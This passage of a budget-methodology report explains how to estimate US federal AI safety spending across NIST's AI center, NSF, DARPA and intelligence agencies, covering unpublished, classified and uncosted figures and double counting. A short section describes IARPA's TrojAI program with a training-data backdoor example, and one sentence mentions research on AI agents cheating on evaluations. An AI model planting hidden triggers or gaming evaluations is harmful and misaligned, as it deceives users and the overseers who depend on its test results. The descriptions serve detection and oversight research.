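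The Commerce Department has another one-off source, its Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which IFP suggests using to expand the center. IFP says the fund typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for the whole department. Any money from it would probably reach NIST as a transfer, perhaps under an uninformative label such as "IT modernization". A coder should therefore look up every transfer into NIST's research account in the apportionment footnotes, even if its label has no connection to AI.

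## Where the public record stops

Searching every budget submission, apportionment and award record will still leave blank cells on the record sheet. A cell may be blank because an agency has the figure but hasn't published it, because the figure is secret, or because nobody has ever calculated it. It helps to work out which reason applies before trying to fill the cell, since a records request might produce an unpublished figure but not one that was never calculated.

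| Reason for the gap | Example | Who has the figure | What might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | What NIST's AI center spends on contracts | The agency's budget office | A records request, a written question from Congress, a reporting requirement or an audit |
| Secret | An intelligence agency's budget for one AI program | The agency and the committees that oversee it | Public awards for part of the sum; declassification for the rest |
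| Never calculated | Safety testing within a larger weapons contract | Nobody | A new recording rule, or an estimate by auditors |

The notes column should give the reason for each blank, because readers may otherwise take it for zero.

### Small sums inside large ones

Most of the gaps at NIST come from aggregation. The FY2026 act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives a large sum, and the smaller amounts within it appear only in less formal documents, if at all.

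| Level | FY2026 ($ million) | Share of the account | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's main research account | 1,249.2 | 100% | The act |
| The account without projects requested by members of Congress | 843.9 | 67.6% | The act, by subtraction |
| The AI line | 56.0 | 4.5% | A table in NIST's FY2027 submission |
| The AI center | About 11 | 0.9% | One sentence in the same submission |
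| The center's own pay, contracts and grants | Unpublished | Unknown | No public document |

The center accounts for less than 1% of the sum that the law names, and only 1.3% if the members' projects are left out. NIST could close the center or double its budget without changing the account's total.

The other $45 million of the AI line is even harder to trace. *NIST Artificial Intelligence Update* (NIST, 2026), a March presentation, divides the agency's AI work among the center, the Information Technology Laboratory and a program for using AI inside the agency, including for meeting transcription and customer support chatbots. It gives no dollar amounts for any of the three, and it is unclear whether the AI line funds all of them. A coder would give the internal program a 0, so the broad count depends on how much of the $45 million, if any, goes to that program.

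NIST chose to create the AI line. Its submission the previous year listed the same account under laboratory programs, standards coordination and corporate services, with no figure for AI (NIST, 2025). The FY2026 act does not require NIST to keep the newer headings, so a later request could omit the AI line.

### What the object-class tables contain

Object classes are the government's standard categories for what money buys, such as salaries, equipment and grants. NIST's FY2027 submission has separate object-class tables for AI, quantum science and biotechnology, but only the column of requested changes is specific to each subject. The other columns, up to and including the FY2027 base, cover the whole $206.9 million program to which the three subjects belong. Their figures are therefore identical in all three tables and don't show AI's grants and contracts separately.

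The row for research and development contracts is a good example.

| Research contracts, FY2027 ($ million) | AI table | Quantum table | Biotechnology table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23.855 | 23.855 | 23.855 |
| Requested change | +2.963 | −4.564 | −4.134 |
| Estimate | 26.818 | 19.291 | 19.721 |

Each estimate is what the whole program would spend on contracts if Congress made only that table's change. NIST actually requested $18.120 million for the program's research contracts, which is the base with all three changes applied.

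AI's own costs can therefore be read only in the requested increase of $16.053 million:

- pay and benefits, $5.083 million (32%);
- research contracts and grants, $3.792 million (24%);
- equipment, communications and utilities, $3.751 million (23%);
- everything else, $3.427 million (21%).

Applying these percentages to the existing $56.9 million base would be a mistake, because the work already under way may differ considerably from a plan to hire 34 people and buy equipment.

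The cuts to quantum science and biotechnology set an upper limit on AI's existing contracts. NIST can't cut more than a subject's existing contracts, so these two subjects must account for at least $8.698 million of the $23.855 million base, which leaves at most $15.157 million for AI. Similarly, the $12.335 million cut to quantum grants leaves at most $28.674 million of the $41.009 million grant base for AI. These limits are loose, but they show that the full amounts in the AI table can't all be AI spending.

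### Getting an unpublished figure

NIST almost certainly has the missing breakdown, since it could divide the requested AI increase by object class and state the center's base separately. The FY2026 spend plan also exists but is not public. Gates and Szakal still listed it as under executive branch review in June.

Anyone can request such records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies have 20 working days to respond, though they often take much longer. They may withhold drafts and internal advice, which would probably include a spend plan under review. It is better to request figures for money already committed, such as the center's FY2025 obligations by object class, because NIST would have weaker grounds for withholding a record of past spending. The request should ask for the figures in whatever form the accounting system produces, because the law doesn't require an agency to compile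 a new analysis.

Members of Congress can ask agencies directly for missing figures. The House Science Committee (2026) prepared a charter for a July budget hearing that included NIST's funding. After such a hearing, members can send written questions for the record, and the committee normally prints the answers with the transcript. The most useful question is one that requires a number, such as "How much did NIST obligate for the center in FY2025 from its own appropriation?", rather than a general one about whether NIST takes AI safety seriously. Answers can take months, and some don't address the question, but a direct answer gives the coder an official source to cite.

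A reporting requirement is more useful for a time series because it produces a figure every year. One model is the operating plans that the Senate Appropriations Committee expects 45 days after enactment of its FY2027 health and education bill. Congress could require NIST to submit a short report on the center's obligations after each fiscal year. It should also require NIST to publish the report, since sending a spend plan to the committees doesn't make it public.

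Auditors can go further than any of these methods because they can open contract files and interview the officials who signed them. In 2026, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, GSA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. A similar audit could separate the center's costs even if NIST's accounts mixed them with other AI work. But GAO chose so few purchases to examine in depth that audits are better for checking one year's figures than for producing them annually.

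### Secret budgets

The intelligence agencies publish their combined budgets but almost no further detail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, their money is split between the National Intelligence Program, which serves the strategic needs of policymakers, and the Military Intelligence Program, which supports tactical military needs. The law requires the President to disclose the total requested for the national program, but the Director of National Intelligence need not disclose anything more about the request.

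The request for the National Intelligence Program was $81.9 billion for FY2026 and, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), the same for FY2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists $50.0 billion for the military program. That is 62% more than the $30.9 billion Congress appropriated for FY2026, as reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

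Readers can't infer anything about AI safety from either the unchanged total or the large increase. The published totals are also rounded to the nearest $100 million, so a $40 million research program could begin or end without changing them.

#### A public program without a public sum

Agencies may keep a program's budget secret while describing its work openly. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds speculative research for the intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the military. Its TrojAI program develops ways to find hidden behavior that an attacker planted in an AI model during training.

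NIST, which hosts a public leaderboard for the program, gives the example of a model trained to recognize traffic signs. An attacker adds a few training images of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled as speed limit signs. A self-driving car using the model might then drive through a stop sign with a sticky note on it. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, the attacker needs a trigger that rarely appears in normal use, so that the model otherwise works as expected and users don't become suspicious. Ordinary testing may therefore miss the problem.

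IARPA's fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024) describes the program's purpose as detecting Trojan attacks in a completed AI system before deployment. That is robustness work, so the program qualifies for level 2. But there is no published funding figure for TrojAI or for any AI budget line that contains it, so it adds nothing to either count.

Award records may show part of the cost. The Army Research Office issued a TrojAI call for proposals in partnership with IARPA, so the Army may appear as the awarding agency. Boston University's *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022) names a team that includes SRI International and Stony Brook University. A coder could search USAspending for Army awards to those three institutions and keep those whose descriptions match the program. The total would be a minimum, because it would leave out other teams, government staff and probably NIST's work on the leaderboard.

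#### Classified defense lines

TrojAI has a public description but no public dollar figure. Some lines in the Defense Department's research budget, titled "Classified Programs", list only a sum. Others, like DARPA's $974 million project for advanced technology, combine public and classified work. A coder can't assign a level to classified work because every level depends on the wording of a description. These lines should stay out of both counts, with a note that the defense total may be incomplete. Including them in the broad count would add very large sums without evidence that they relate to AI.

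More testing of AI models may now become secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Senator Ted Budd (2026) described the order in a letter to two White House officials and asked them to let NIST's center keep publishing its research where possible. If testing moved from the center to the NSA, the strict count would fall even if the government did more testing. The Treasury and the cybersecurity agency publish budget justifications, so part of the cost could still appear there.

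#### Who can see the secret figures

The congressional intelligence committees can examine secret budgets in closed session. The House committee approved its FY2027 authorization bill in July, with AI and financial accountability among its priorities (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). A records request is unlikely to work because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information.

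Congress can change what the agencies must disclose. Before 2007, no law required them to publish even the total appropriated for the national program. Congress added that requirement on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, and the first published budget request followed in February 2011, according to ODNI. A similar law could require one combined figure for AI safety research at all the intelligence agencies. The objection is that a total covering three or four programs would reveal much more than one covering $81.9 billion of activity, especially if a sudden change showed that a program had started or ended.

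### Work that nobody has costed

Suppose the Air Force pays a company $200 million to develop an autonomous aircraft. The company's engineers spend some of their time finding out when its vision system fails and some making the system more accurate, often in the same week and on the same software. The company bills all of it as software development. Nobody had a reason to record the cost of the safety work separately, so no figure for it exists, even in secret or unpublished records.

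Published estimates of military AI spending don't show how much goes to safety. GovWin IQ's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* finds $20.9 billion in FY2025 requests, but it counts the full cost of every program that uses AI, even if AI is only one of several technologies in it. Anyone estimating the safety share of that money would first need to know the AI share.

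The Defense Department may not have a complete list of the projects either. It had at least 685 AI projects, including about 232 in the Army and 215 in the Navy, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), but the data behind the count was incomplete. In another GAO audit, covered by The Washington Times (2026), the Pentagon's research office estimated that it was aware of only 70% to 80% of what the armed services were developing in AI and several other fields.

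Staff time is just as uncertain. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. Without a complete list of those staff, no one can add up the hours they spend on safety.

NIST's center has a smaller version of the same problem. Its staff test models for general skill in programming, reasoning and mathematics, and for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. They have also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations. That research both makes capability scores more accurate and exposes unintended behavior, so a timesheet that named the project would not show how to divide the hours between capability and safety.

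Even a small change in the assumed split between safety and other work matters. NIST planned for 82 full-time working years on its AI line in FY2026, which would cost $19.5 million at the wider program's average of about $238,000 each. Every 10 percentage points of staff time classified as safety work would add almost $2 million to the estimate, and the researchers themselves might reasonably disagree by more than 10 points about how much of their time to classify that way.

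#### Why disclosure cannot help

A disclosure rule applies only to information that someone has recorded. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act does not oblige agencies to create or keep documents. Declassification wouldn't help either, since a secret file on the aircraft contract would contain the same bill for software development, with no separate figure for safety. If a member of Congress asked for the safety share, the Air Force could only refuse or estimate it.

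Congress could instead require agencies and contractors to record safety work separately from now on. They would first need a shared definition, and people would still have to judge mixed tasks. Managers might also be tempted to relabel ordinary testing as safety work if they thought a high figure would please Congress. The rule would not cover past years, for which auditors could at best sample some projects, interview the engineers and estimate a share. That estimate should have its own column on the record sheet, with the method and margin of error, because it would be a new calculation and not a recovered budget figure.

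### How much detail to require

Security is the strongest reason for intelligence agencies to limit the budget detail they publish. Separate figures for testing models against particular biological or cyber threats could show an adversary which threats worry the government most. This argument is much weaker for the total budget of NIST's center, because NIST has already published the center's base budget, the purposes of the proposed increase, and the job titles and pay grades of the people it wants to hire.

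Agencies also need flexibility, especially in a field where a new model can change the testing plan within weeks. If Congress divided the center's $11 million into five equal lines of $2.2 million, NIST would have to notify the appropriations committees before adding even a few hundred thousand dollars to any of them, because the notice rule depends partly on a percentage of each line. Reporting obligations after the year ends, instead of fixing the division in advance, would let NIST move money as its work changed and still show where the money went.

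One employee working full time on reporting would use roughly 2% of the center's base. A yearly summary from existing accounts should need far less, but asking every researcher to record how each day was split between capability and safety work could easily cost more and produce doubtful numbers.

Congress already obtains finer figures on other subjects, which is the best reply to all three objections. The FY2026 act specifies a separate $37 million for NIST's Manufacturing USA program, less than the AI line. The paragraph that omits AI also caps spending on official receptions at $5,000. For every NIST construction project costing more than $5 million, the act requires a cost estimate with projections for five more years. It also gives a lifetime cost of $11,322,125,000 for the main polar weather satellite program.

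Some of these comparisons are unfair to NIST. It is easier to work out the cost of a building or satellite than of research by people who share equipment and work on several projects. OpenOMB lists a separate $2.9 million for NIST's law enforcement standards office, an amount equal to about a quarter of the center's base, but part of that money comes from the Justice Department and so needs separate tracking. The case for more detail is therefore strong for the center, which has its own staff and mission, but weaker for safety work spread across other programs.

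Congress could still use the FY2027 agreement to ask for the center's year-end obligations. If it passes a full-year stopgap without a joint explanatory statement, where such requests usually go, it would have to put the request in the law itself or in a separate letter to NIST.

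## Adding the lines into a range and comparing it with other estimates

Until agencies report their safety spending directly, any total has to be a range, with the strict count at the lower end and the broad count at the upper end. The broad count is an upper limit only for spending in the published lines, so classified programs and work that nobody has costed could push actual spending above it.

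A midpoint would look more precise than the range but mean very little. Nearly all of the broad count comes from NSF's AI theme, so a midpoint would assume that about half of NSF's AI research is safety work, and NSF has published nothing to support that share or any other. A legislator may reasonably object that such a wide range is hard to use. In that case it is better to quote one end with its label, as in the narrow but correct statement "Congress allowed up to $10 million for NIST's AI center in FY2026."

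### The range for fiscal year 2026

The table shows new budget authority at NIST, NSF and DARPA in millions of dollars, with enacted amounts and requests in separate columns. "Missing" means the agency has not published the figure or a coder has not yet copied it from a budget book. "None named" means the documents list no separate sum for safety work.

| Line | Strict count, enacted | Broad count, enacted | Broad count, requested |
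|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI center | 0 to 10.0 | Part of NIST's AI line | Part of NIST's AI line |
| NIST's AI line | Only the center | 56.0 | Missing |
| NSF's National AI Research Resource | None named | 30.0 | Part of NSF's AI theme |
| NSF's AI theme | None named | Missing, apart from the 30.0 above | 655.23 |
| DARPA's ANSR | None named | Missing | 4.0 |
| DARPA's CLARA | None named | Missing | Missing |
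| DARPA's GARD, AIQ and SABER | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Total of published figures | 0 to 10.0 | 86.0 | 659.23 |

The center's ceiling and the $30 million come from Federal Budget IQ's account of the explanatory statement. The $56.0 million comes from NIST's latest submission, and the ANSR request comes from Forecast International. GARD, AIQ and SABER are the DARPA programs most likely to qualify for level 1, so the strict total will probably rise once someone adds their amounts from DARPA's budget books.

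The enacted broad total for FY2026 is $86.0 million, 87% below the requested total, because NSF has not published its AI figure for that year. The gap is not evidence of a cut by Congress, which gave NSF more than twice what the administration had requested. The table should therefore present $86.0 million as the minimum for the broad count, not as an upper limit.

A reader who needs a rough upper figure can estimate the missing NSF cell. Congress kept NSF's main research account at its FY2025 level, so NSF may have kept AI funding near the $965.18 million in its FY2025 plan, or it may have cut it to the $655.23 million requested. Adding NIST's $56.0 million gives a broad count of about $711 million to $1,021 million, before any DARPA money. This range belongs in the notes as an estimate, because neither Congress nor NSF has set an FY2026 AI total within it.

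### Changing one rule

The broad count depends mostly on how large a budget line can be and still be counted as containing safety work. The next table shows the count for the FY2026 requests under four versions of this rule.

| What the coder includes | Broad count, requested ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Named programs only | 4.0 |
| Named programs and the NSF computing directorate's AI funding | 288.5 |
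| Named programs and NSF's whole AI theme | 659.2 |
| The same, with two wide DARPA program elements | Roughly 1,360 |

The third row follows the coding rule, since NSF listed explainability and robustness among its AI research topics. The second row is a reasonable alternative because it leaves out fields that mostly use AI as a tool. The fourth row adds the $360.5 million that HigherGov lists for DARPA's Emerging Opportunities element and the $345.6 million for Advanced Enabling Technologies. Both elements are so broad that the resulting total is a poor measure of AI safety spending. The strict count is the same under all four rules.

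Using obligations instead of appropriations for NIST's AI line lowers the FY2025 figure by 25%, from $51.0 million to $38.2 million, and raises the FY2026 figure by 25%, from $56.0 million to a planned $70.0 million. Growth between the two years would then be 83% instead of 10%.

The strict count for FY2026 also becomes less certain. From the start of that fiscal year to April, NIST committed about $1.4 million of the center's Technology Modernization Fund money, so the minimum is no longer zero. The maximum is about $30 million, though NIST probably committed far less. That maximum assumes the center could use its $11 million base, the $5.2 million left from the fund and all $14.0 million carried over on the AI line.

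The one clear advantage of using obligations is that it brings NSF's safety grants into the strict count. For FY2024, the $10.0 million that NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would equal the ceiling for NIST's center.

### Counting each dollar once

The record sheet should list each row's parent, the larger line that contains it. A total can include the parent or its parts, but not both. ARI (2026), a letter to House appropriators from a coalition of advocacy groups, companies and universities, correctly includes the center's $10 million in NIST's $55 million for AI. By the same rule, when NSF publishes its FY2026 AI total, the coder should replace the $30 million for the research resource with that total.

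A transfer is counted under the agency that receives it, in the year the money arrives, so the Technology Modernization Fund's investment adds nothing to new budget authority for FY2026. When one agency buys services from another, only the buyer's obligation counts.

Joint programs need more care because each partner may announce the full amount. AI Forge, a research program on AI for national security, could raise this problem. DARPA and NSF developed it together and are working closely with NIST's center, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Suppose the program awarded $30 million, with $20 million from DARPA and $10 million from NSF. If both agencies announced $30 million, a coder working from the announcements would record $60 million. The coder should enter each agency's own contribution, then check whether NSF's share is already in its AI theme.

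### Keeping requests apart from enacted sums

Filling the gaps in the FY2026 table with whichever figure is available for each agency would mix enacted and requested amounts. NIST's enacted $56.0 million, NSF's requested $655.23 million and DARPA's requested $4.0 million add up to $715.2 million, a total that was neither requested nor enacted.

Published work can also blur the distinction between requested and enacted funding. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts federal investment in non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in FY2025. That is very close to the $3,316.1 million NITRD lists as the request for AI research that year. If CSIS used the NITRD figure, it described a request as money invested. The FY2025 request is 11% higher than the most recent enacted total in the same NITRD table, which is $2,977.5 million for FY2024.

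Two laws provided defense research money for FY2026. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) lists $144.9 billion from the annual act and $65.5 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law in separate columns. Adding them together makes the research budget appear to have grown 47% from FY2025, though the annual money grew only 1%.

### Published estimates of spending

The estimates below cover either NIST's center alone or federal AI work in general. None is a total for safety work across agencies, so they cannot directly confirm the range.

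The narrowest estimate comes from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024) compares announced funding for government AI safety institutes and ranks the American one last, with at most $10 million for FY2024 and FY2025. This is close to a strict count of funding for that one institute, but it omits money the Technology Modernization Fund had awarded the institute by the time the comparison appeared in September 2024.

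FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in FY2026 and in each of the two previous years. The article presents a ceiling as the amount received and leaves out the fund's money. It also gives a figure for FY2025, when Congress set none.

IFP's figure of about $15 million is higher because it includes half of the fund's investment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the same figure with the same breakdown, so it only weakly supports IFP's estimate. Transformer also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff.

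Totals for all federal AI work are at the other extreme. NITRD divides its figures into technical categories, none of which is for safety. The $10 million ceiling for NIST's center in FY2024 equals about 0.3% of that year's NITRD total of $2,977.5 million, but this is not the safety share of federal AI research, because it leaves out safety work at NSF, DARPA and elsewhere.

SCSP (2024), a technology policy think tank, compiled five years of figures on federal AI research funding, mainly from budget requests. It warned that agencies lack standardized, timely reporting and that stopgap funding laws make program-level money especially hard to track. These problems affect a safety total even more because the sums are smaller.

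In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) used contract records and found that federal AI spending was rising sharply and concentrated in the Defense Department. Contract records leave out NSF's grants and the salaries of NIST's testers, and many contracts pay for using AI rather than studying its risks.

### Spending and need

An estimate of need is based on the work someone wants done, so it can be many times larger than spending without either being wrong. The two figures are easy to confuse in the debate over NIST's center because they often appear in the same article.

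| Figure for NIST's AI center | $ million a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| FY2026 directive | Up to 10 | Enacted ceiling |
| NIST's stated base | 11 | Cost of continuing existing work |
| IFP's FY2026 figure | About 15 | Money available |
| House science committee bill | 20 | Proposed authorization |
| IFP's "limited" center | 26 | Need |
| FY2027 request | 27 | Request |
| IFP's "equipped" center | 84 | Need |
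| Representative Obernolte's figure | Close to 100 | Need |

IFP estimated the staff needed for each task that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives the center. It consulted people at AI evaluation organizations and compared its results with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK institute. For the equipped center, the tasks cost $52.0 million, nearly half of it for developing evaluations and standards. Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. The limited center would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but leave out many secondary tasks.

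NIST's own figures provide a partial check on IFP's cost per person. IFP assumes about $350,000 a year for each employee, adds 10% for other overhead, and then adds 18% of the result for contracts and computing, for a total of about $454,000. NIST's FY2027 request works out to about $472,000 for each new position, so IFP's estimate looks reasonable.

The number of people is much more debatable. At $454,000 each, $84 million would pay for about 185 people, twice the 93 positions on NIST's entire AI line in FY2026. Whether the center needs that many depends on which tasks it should do itself and which it could leave to companies or other agencies. IFP is not neutral, since it wants Congress to expand the center, but it publishes its assumptions, so a critic can remove a task and recalculate.

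Obernolte's figure is harder to test because FedScoop's report of it includes no calculation. The congressman said at a House hearing in July 2026 that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year" once its role was settled. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed at the hearing that the center could use more resources but did not name a sum.

Transformer attributes the $20 million in Obernolte's bill to a House rule that keeps such bills below a limit set by the Appropriations Committee, so the figure is not a competing estimate of need.

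IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its center the same share of total government spending as the UK gives its institute. This figure compares the two governments' priorities. It does not measure what the American center spends or what its work would cost. Total government spending includes items such as pensions, which do not affect how many staff an institute needs.

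### A checklist for someone else's total

1. Find the fiscal year and stage of every figure. Requests, authorizations and enacted sums should not be in one total.
2. Check that the total uses only budget authority, only obligations or only outlays.
3. Look up the original wording of each sum. If it is "up to" an amount, the minimum is zero.
4. Look for a line added to its parent, a transfer counted at both agencies, or a joint award counted once for each funder.
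5. Find the words that connect each line to safety, then remove the largest line and see how much of the total is left.
6. See whether the author treated missing figures as zero, left them blank or estimated them.
7. Trace repeated figures to the first calculation. Several articles may depend on one footnote.
8. Decide whether the total measures what the government spends or what someone thinks it should spend.
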